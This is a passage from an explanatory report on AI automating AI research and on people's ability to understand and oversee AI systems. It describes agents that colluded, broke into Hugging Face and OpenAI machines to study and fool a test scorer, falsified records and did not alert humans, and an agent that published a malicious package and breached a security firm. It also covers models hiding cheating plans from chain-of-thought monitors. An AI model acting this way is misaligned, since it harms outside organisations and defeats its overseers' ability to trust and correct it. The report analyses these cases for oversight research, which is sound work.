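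The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that one had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI excels at, because both reward great persistence in trying ideas that people never got round to. The comparison is weak in that AI research results can take longer to check. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing a new idea for training large models may require training one.

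### What the companies report

Anthropic says the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that Claude completed 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. Naam notes that the chart of these estimates shows no cases in which AI completed such work entirely on its own.

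AI can write a large share of the code and still speed up research by much less. If programming took up 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would work about 1.4 times as fast. Choosing what to try next may matter more, and AI shows some sign of improving at that too. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about how to proceed with AI research to those of its models. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

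In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

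Tests outside the companies have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshop standards can be somewhat lower than those of the main programme. Cunningham and colleagues cite a less successful test, *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra describe four attempts to have AI do research on its own. Trehan and Chopra found a range of weaknesses, both in choosing which ideas to pursue and in carrying them out, though four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate.

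### METR's investigation of Anthropic

All of this evidence is about tasks. A speed-up in research should eventually make the models themselves improve faster, and until the autumn of 2026 critics could reasonably say that it hadn't. Naam saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating.

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The company let METR interview staff and gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

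Critics missed much of this because they could see only public models. METR's data included three models that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's estimate in an earlier technical report, which left out the newest models, was 1.7.

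METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply.

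Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several good reasons, given by METR itself, to treat the doubling with caution. The index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. For these and other reasons, METR gave a wider range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish said that publishing it would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. That may be true, but without the evidence outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

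Whether an index shows AI progress accelerating can also depend on its scale. Ord uses the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The rating is the logarithm of another natural measure of strength, and on that measure the programs improved exponentially. Comparing two periods on one scale, as METR did, is still informative, but it doesn't show that AI became useful twice as fast.

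METR also asked staff how much more productive they were with the company's best internal model. The average answer was about 12 times, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those two models are less than five index points apart, a doubling would exceed the 15 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues require. But METR regarded these quick polls as very weak evidence. If staff really worked 12 times as fast while the company progressed only twice as fast, something else must have held them up, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. They more likely overestimated their gains by a lot, though both could be true.

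A doubling is a large effect, and it answers Naam's point that nothing had sped up, but it does not show that the loop sustains itself. If AI made research twice as productive and then stopped getting more useful, progress would speed up for a while, then fall back towards its old pace as ideas got harder to find. METR attributes only part of the speed-up to AI, a gain of 1.7 times. Even that gain, spread over the same 16 index points, would leave the loop between four and five times too weak to sustain itself. But most of the gain seems to have come within the last year, so the loop was probably stronger by the end of that period than its average over the whole period.

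METR saw no evidence of a major shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. It also found signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. If that happens, people will do less of the research and have fewer chances to notice when something goes wrong.

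### The AI 2027 timetable

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to put dates on the loop. In the scenario, AI makes a leading company's algorithmic research 50 percent faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers in August, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. *Transformer* describes the sequence behind such scenarios. AI first automates programming and AI research, because the results are easy to check and the experts are close at hand. It then produces training data for its successors and finds a way to learn as efficiently as people do, after which it can learn most other work with little human data.

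People have graded the scenario very differently. Its authors checked their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about two thirds of the predicted pace. The scenario forecast that in July 2026 AI would succeed at 80 percent of tasks lasting about 11 hours. Naam compares this with OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes, a 44-fold shortfall. Mowshowitz concludes from METR's finding of a twofold speed-up that reality is several months ahead of the scenario.

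These grades can all be correct because each applies to something different. In 2026 AI was much less independent than the scenario's task lengths suggest, but it seems to have sped up research at one company by about as much as the scenario predicted. The speed-up matters more for how soon the next models arrive, while what happens after that depends more on independence, since the scenario's later stages require AI that does the research itself.

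Many researchers take the later stages seriously. Severin Field and co-authors interviewed 25 researchers in 2025. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and that 20 called it a severe and urgent risk. But someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 5 percent might well agree that it "could" happen.

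Numerical forecasts were lower. In August 2025 METR published a small study in which it asked how likely it was that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 8 percent. METR's estimate 15 months later of a 1.3 to 3 times speed-up at Anthropic would probably have surprised most of these forecasters, although it uses a different measure and covers only one company.

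Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the report on Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates. He says Paul Christiano, who had made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, now expected very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and thinks it is a mistake to treat full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

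## 2016 to 2026: how much people can follow of what AI systems do

As AI does more of the research, people will see less of it for themselves and depend more on being able to work out what the AI did. The scenario's third claim is that they won't be able to. That could mean they can't foresee what a system will do, can't explain afterwards why it did it, or can't tell whether the result is sound or harmful. There is now evidence on all three, and it is much more encouraging for some kinds of work than for others.

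### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vinge's limit on foresight applies more to a superhuman system's actions than to their results. In 2008 Yudkowsky illustrated this with a chess game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player would guess the same next move for either of them, but could still predict that Kasparov will probably win.

The prediction works because everyone knows Kasparov is trying to win. If he might be losing on purpose, Mr G couldn't use Kasparov's skill to predict the result. In the same way, someone who doesn't know an AI's goal can predict only that the AI will probably achieve it. Even a correct prediction may not help someone prevent the result, since Mr G may be quite sure he will lose and still be unable to avoid it.

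Even predicting the winner can fail. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It exposed KataGo's frequent failure to detect when a large ring of its own stones was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. A system can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still do badly in a situation that nobody has tested.

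### Move 37

The best-known example of a baffling move by a machine comes from March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games which moves people tend to play, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it searched possible continuations and estimated who would win from each.

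At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players had long believed that a stone so far from the edge gives the opponent too much territory along the edge. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said he had never seen a human play it and called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply.

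David Silver, who led the project, later looked up the program's figures and found that it had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. This number is only an estimate of what a person would do, though people often quote it as a measure of how good the move was. The program chose the move because its search, which looked further ahead, rated it above the alternatives.

Nobody foresaw move 37, but professionals soon found reasons for it. AlphaGo had given up some territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, and the stone worked well with others already on the board. Players began to use similar moves themselves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves played from 1950 to 2021, and found that both the quality and the novelty of players' decisions rose after superhuman programs appeared. Some of this change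 may reflect memorised openings rather than understanding. The professionals' explanations of move 37 also may not describe how AlphaGo chose it, because the program produced only numbers and gave no reasons.

In the fourth game, Lee in turn made a move that AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and the program went on to lose.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

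Go professionals had to work out move 37 for themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract knowledge from AlphaZero, a superhuman DeepMind program, and teach it to people. AlphaZero had learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

They looked for concepts in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally when it evaluates a position. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so a position shows more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. They used AlphaZero's search as well as its network to find the idea behind a plan. They first tested the method on concepts chess players already have names for. Pushing the activations in the direction of such a concept could make AlphaZero better at puzzles that required that concept, which suggests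 that the program used these directions to choose its moves.

The researchers kept a new concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI that didn't know the concept could learn it from examples.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, and finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

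| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before and 24 after. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king, which in one line made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the idea clever and could explain what the pawn move changed.

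This is good evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system, though the numbers are small. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one. One player did worse on one concept, finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle at the start but missing it in a similar one at the end.

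The selection of concepts matters more, because Schut and colleagues kept only those that another AI could learn from examples. They therefore tested people only on the part of AlphaZero's knowledge that was likely to be teachable. They showed that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much. Their pupils were also among the best players in the world, and each spent a long time on a few dozen positions.

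### Can people understand anything, given enough time?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that some decisions of an advanced AI must be beyond human understanding. An exact explanation of a large network's decision would include every number that contributed to it, which is too many for anyone to follow. A short explanation leaves most of them out, so it is not quite true. Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan after weighing 500 facts about the applicant. The bank can say that his income was too low, but the same income might have been enough with a different job history and a different address.

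Human explanations leave things out too. A doctor who explains why she chose a drug doesn't describe what her neurons did. Her explanation is still useful if it lets others correctly predict when she would have chosen differently. An AI's decision is therefore incomprehensible only if every explanation short enough to follow leads people to badly wrong predictions of this kind. That could well be true of some decisions, but Yampolskiy doesn't show how many.

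Like Vinge, he holds that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do, since anyone who could would be just as intelligent. This argument rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting most of them. It also doesn't show that people would be unable to understand a decision afterwards, since mathematics students regularly understand proofs they could never have found.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues instead that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but he says people can use computers to make up for both. He likens the claim that something is inexplicable to humans, however much help they have, to an appeal to the supernatural.

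Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out every calculation in a language model by hand and still have no idea why it gave the answer it did. The argument works only if whatever matters about the answer also has an explanation that a person can grasp in pieces, and some truths may not have one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by reducing the problem to nearly two thousand cases and having a computer work through them. Mathematicians understand the strategy, but fifty years later nobody has found a proof short enough to work through without a computer.

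Even if Deutsch is right, that may not help much in practice. The computer-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 has about 17 million lines. Someone who read one line a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 97 years to read it. A team could divide up the reading, but then no member would have read the whole proof. An AI's advice on a power grid or a military threat might be useful for only a week, in which case it makes little difference whether people would need ten years to understand it or could never understand it.

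So the limits that matter soonest are probably time and length, which are also easier to address. An AI that explains well could shorten the reading, and people could wait to act until they understand. Neither would work for a decision if Yampolskiy is right about it.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words, which makes them easier to follow than AlphaZero. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about forty co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on why people can read this reasoning and what might stop them.

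Part of the reason is how the models work. A model produces one fragment of text at a time, and for each fragment its calculations pass through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps in a row than there are layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. Since it learned to write from human text, its notes are mostly in human language. A person or another AI can read them, and may notice a plan to cheat before the model carries it out.

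Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only for tasks hard enough that the model has to write out its reasoning. A harmful action that takes little thought may leave no trace there. Models also write reasoning that leaves out what determined their answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 only 39 percent.

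Korbak and colleagues describe several ways developers could lose the readability that remains. If developers reward a model only for correct results, nothing keeps its notes in plain English, and over long training the notes might turn into a private shorthand. Developers could also build models that pass numbers instead of words from one step to the next. Such a model might reason better, because a list of numbers can hold more information than a word, but people could not understand its notes.

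Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. When they penalised it for revealing such plans, it cheated less at first, but then learned to cheat without writing the plans down. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as a warning therefore have to resist penalising what it reveals, even when it reveals something bad.

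Monitoring has since become harder. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, and Chan and colleagues likewise say that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. A more capable model can solve more problems without notes, and it may also be better at evading its monitors. This doesn't make the notes useless, but a safety plan that depends on reading them has to assume they will remain informative in models that don't exist yet. Korbak and colleagues themselves called the opportunity fragile.

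### Looking inside the network

If researchers can't rely on models to write down their reasons, they can look for those reasons in the network itself. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced some of its answers. They broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each stand for something recognisable, such as a city or a rhyme, and worked out which features influenced which others.

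One of their examples was 36 + 59, which the model worked on along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum, while the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. The explanation was clear and the arithmetic was correct, but the network had not used that method. Presumably the model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned separately how to do it.

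People can discover how a model reached an answer even when the model's own account is wrong, but they can't yet do it routinely. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only part of the mechanism. They said it took hours to understand what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words. By comparison, an agent that works on a research problem for a day may produce hundreds of thousands of words.

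Understanding models would be much quicker if they could report on their own internal states. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested whether they can. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Because he knew which concept he had inserted, he could tell a true report from a made-up one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at this, named the right concept about 20 percent of the time. This shows that a model can describe some of its internal states, but that success rate is too low to be much use for catching a dangerous plan. Nor does the result show that a model would report honestly when it had a reason not to.

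### Proofs that nobody understands

In mathematics, people can know that an answer is right without an explanation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the successful work into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription version of OpenAI's chatbot. The claimed results include a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

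Some of this work is much easier to trust than the rest. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People have to check the others by reading the argument and looking for mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs.

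The most extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof, as Lean code. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their announcement that they had "full confidence" in it.

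International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's view that no human fully understood the proof at the beginning of December. Maynard was very pleased that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach, but Claude's later steps used some mathematics he had not mastered. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

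Mathematicians have used computers to check proofs before. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for help in 2020 because hardly anyone else knew his field well enough to check one of his proofs. Volunteers translated it into code, and after half a year the computer confirmed it. Scholze already understood his proof and wanted to be sure it was correct. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians are sure of the proof but still have to understand it. Researchers have started to turn the code into shorter explanations, and someone may well find a simpler proof, so the lack of understanding could be temporary.

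### Why a proof can be checked without being understood

A person can check a route through an enormous maze by following it one step at a time. If no step crosses a wall and the last one ends at the exit, the route is good. The checker doesn't need to know why the route turns left at a certain point or how anyone found it, and she doesn't need to trust the person who drew it.

Lean works in much the same way. A small program called the kernel checks each line of a proof against fixed logical rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that only this kernel has to be trustworthy, not the person or AI that produced the proof. Because the kernel could contain a mistake, people have written independent versions in several programming languages, and two of them are unlikely to share the same bug. Several of these versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the versions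 come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

People still have to check that the code proves the intended statement, because a proof checker only confirms that the proof is valid. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI had solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for more than thirty years, and a proof checker confirmed the solution. But Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, and in two of them he left out an important condition. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the AI had solved the easier version, which follows from a known result.

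This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes only a few lines and Mathlib already contained a version to compare it with. People can read those few lines carefully while the computer checks the other 17 million.

An AI's plan for acting in the world has no such checker. Suppose an AI proposes a new way of running a country's power grid that should make electricity cheaper. No set of rules can determine what each step will lead to, because that depends on the weather, worn parts and how customers and hostile governments react. Nor has anyone defined "harmless" exactly enough to check the result against it. Engineers can simulate the plan, try it in one town and keep the old system ready. These precautions help, but a month-long trial can miss a fault that takes a year to appear. A trial also can't rule out that the AI has its own aims and is behaving well only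 until the trial ends.

The checking of Alpöge's proof shows the difference within a single piece of work. The checkers didn't need to trust Claude about the mathematics, because whether the code was a valid proof didn't depend on who had written it. But code can contain more than mathematics, and running it can do harm, so they worked on an exported copy that could not run anything harmful. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone also rebuilt the whole project on an isolated machine without a network connection.

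Software falls between proofs and plans in how fully people can check it. Engineers can prove that a program never writes to a certain file or always sorts a list correctly, but not that it will never help anyone do harm, because they can't state that as a precise property of the code. Checkers therefore give people more protection when an AI's tasks have exact specifications, but many of the jobs people most want it to do have none.

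In AI research, when an AI designs its successor, people can test whether the new system solves more problems or runs on fewer chips, but they have no comparable test of whether it has the goals they intended. A company could verify every improvement in ability for ten generations and still not know whether the goals had changed. This is the most worrying combination for the scenario, because self-improvement can continue at full speed while the people in charge can't tell whether it is safe.

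### Too much to read

People can also lose oversight of work they are able to understand if there is too much of it. One specialist who took a working week to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 14 years. Hundreds of specialists could finish much faster, but they would have to drop their own work, and only a few of them would know each subject well enough. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* says that AI has solved hundreds of open problems since September 2026 and left mathematicians with thousands of pages to go through. The Association for Human Mathematics protested that publishing more than 700 files at once demonstrated power, not scholarship.

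The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted was less hostile, but said people needed time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know. Mathematicians can take that time because an unread proof does no damage, but people overseeing AI agents often can't read about an action until the agents have already taken it.

A company that automated its research would produce far more than 722 manuscripts. OpenAI can already generate about 10 trillion fragments of text a day. A person who reads all day gets through perhaps 150,000, so it would take more than 60 million people to keep up.

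People can check a random sample of an AI's actions, which works well for common problems. If they check one action in every thousand, they will almost certainly catch at least one case of something the AI does wrong 5,000 times, but they have only a one in a thousand chance of catching something it does once. A single action might be enough to copy a model's weights to an outside computer. Agents can also act together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the company Hugging Face, and someone who reads one agent's work may not see what the group is doing.

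Other AI systems can read everything, and companies already use them as monitors. A monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches, just as an auditor doesn't have to be able to run the firm. But people then have to rely on a monitor they can't fully check either. If the same developer trained both systems in the same kind of way, the monitor may have the same blind spots. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

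People could also insist on approving every important step themselves. The research would then go no faster than they could read, and the company would lose most of the speed it had hoped to gain by automating the work. A rival that checked less would move ahead, so people may decide not to follow what AI does even where they can.

That choice would become harder to reverse over time. Researchers learn to spot a bad experiment largely by running experiments, and Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less AI research could lose the expertise to find and fix problems. A company might keep experienced staff to review the AI's work for a few years, but if nobody trained their successors, the reviewers would eventually be people who had never done the research themselves.

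## 2026: AI agents that harmed outsiders while pursuing a task

Until 2026, the evidence for the scenario's fourth claim came from thought experiments, theorems and comparisons with other species. That year, AI agents at two leading companies broke into outside organisations' systems while working on tests. Nobody had told them to, and they do not seem to have been hostile to the organisations. These are the closest real cases to the analogy of builders destroying an anthill, although the agents destroyed very little.

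### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. These models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Each task gave an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

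Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. In those messages, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

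OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

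The attack escalated on Saturday 11 July, when one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems early in the morning. Within hours, hundreds of others had switched from their other work to help. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that they ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process the company's datasets. They also read private data and collected credentials for other internal systems.

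Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a statement that the only customer content accessed in the attack was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to the police.

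Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

### Means and side effects

The agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately, to look for something useful there, so the break-in itself was not a side effect. In the ant analogy, by contrast, the builders want nothing from the ants. The agents were more like Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines to win more games. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, because it did nothing to help the agents. An employee who worked on the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

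A smaller event the week before fits the anthill analogy better. On 4 July, agents generated so much activity that they knocked out an internal OpenAI service they were using. The outage didn't help them, and there is no sign that any of them intended it.

Many of the agents knew what they were doing, like the manager in Tegmark's version of the ant story. METR found strong evidence that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours still joined the attack. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

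Some of the agents showed restraint, though. OpenAI describes agents that read the message board, decided the attack was wrong and left. Another agent with access to somebody's email proposed sending a researcher a polite request for data, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be manipulative. Another decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

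The last two examples fit Christiano's point that even slight concern can matter when acting on it requires little sacrifice, since the agents gave up things they could do without. They usually set aside their scruples when these conflicted with something they were trying to get.

### A passing score

METR had AI sort through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

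| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| To learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned them the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. METR's account better explains why agents took part even when they were already sure their task was impossible, since no solution could have helped them.

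Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got the flags too, so they set out to learn how it worked and fool it. OpenAI's version actually checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI wanted the agents to use a particular flaw, but they were pursuing a passing score. That goal was misaligned, but it differed only slightly from the assigned task, unlike a goal as alien as making paperclips. OpenAI's own training had probably increased the difference. The company later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it.

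Some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which isn't what instrumental convergence predicts for an agent that cares only about its own score. Bostrom made an exception for agents whose copies can carry on with the same goal, but these agents had different tasks. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating carried over from training that taught agents to work in teams. The agents also trusted each other too easily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline.

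### Six weeks to find the reasons

Hugging Face worked out within hours what the intruders had done, by having AI go through a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial AI models refused to help because the log was full of attack commands, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. It still didn't know which model had attacked it when it published its findings on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

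The reasons for the attack took longer to emerge. At the end of July, *Fortune* reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR published its finding about the scorer on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

The investigation was easier because the agents had written out their reasoning and showed no sign of any plan to alter it, although many aimed to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, and all the falsified entries METR found were small tests.

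Even so, three investigators with six days at OpenAI's offices could not read everything. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of fragments of text. If the average was 3 million fragments, a person reading all day, every day would need about 70 years to get through them. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote over a thousand pages of their own.

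Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The agent analysing the change didn't make clear that the description was deceptive, and a second agent suggested that the first had made the change sound too worrying. METR saw no proof that the analysing agents lied but couldn't rule it out. Monitors that miss the same things as the systems they check are therefore already a practical problem.

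METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months. People could see that the break-in was wrong without those answers. They failed to stop the agents mainly because nobody was reading what the agents wrote.

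### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. SC Media describes one case, in which a Claude Mythos 5 agent was following setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent software package. The agent published a malicious package on a public site for programmers, and in about an hour the package ran on 15 real systems. One program that installed it was a security scanner, which exposed credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's network.

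Most of the owners of those 15 systems were probably bystanders, so the harm to them looks more like a side effect than anything in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent chose to enter the security company's network as a means to an end. As far as the public account shows, it was pursuing its assigned test and had no separate aim. It is less clear whether it knew the systems were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it made a mistake rather than knowingly disregarding other people. The public learned of the earliest breach about three months later, but that delay doesn't show how long Anthropic needed to reconstruct the agents' reasons.

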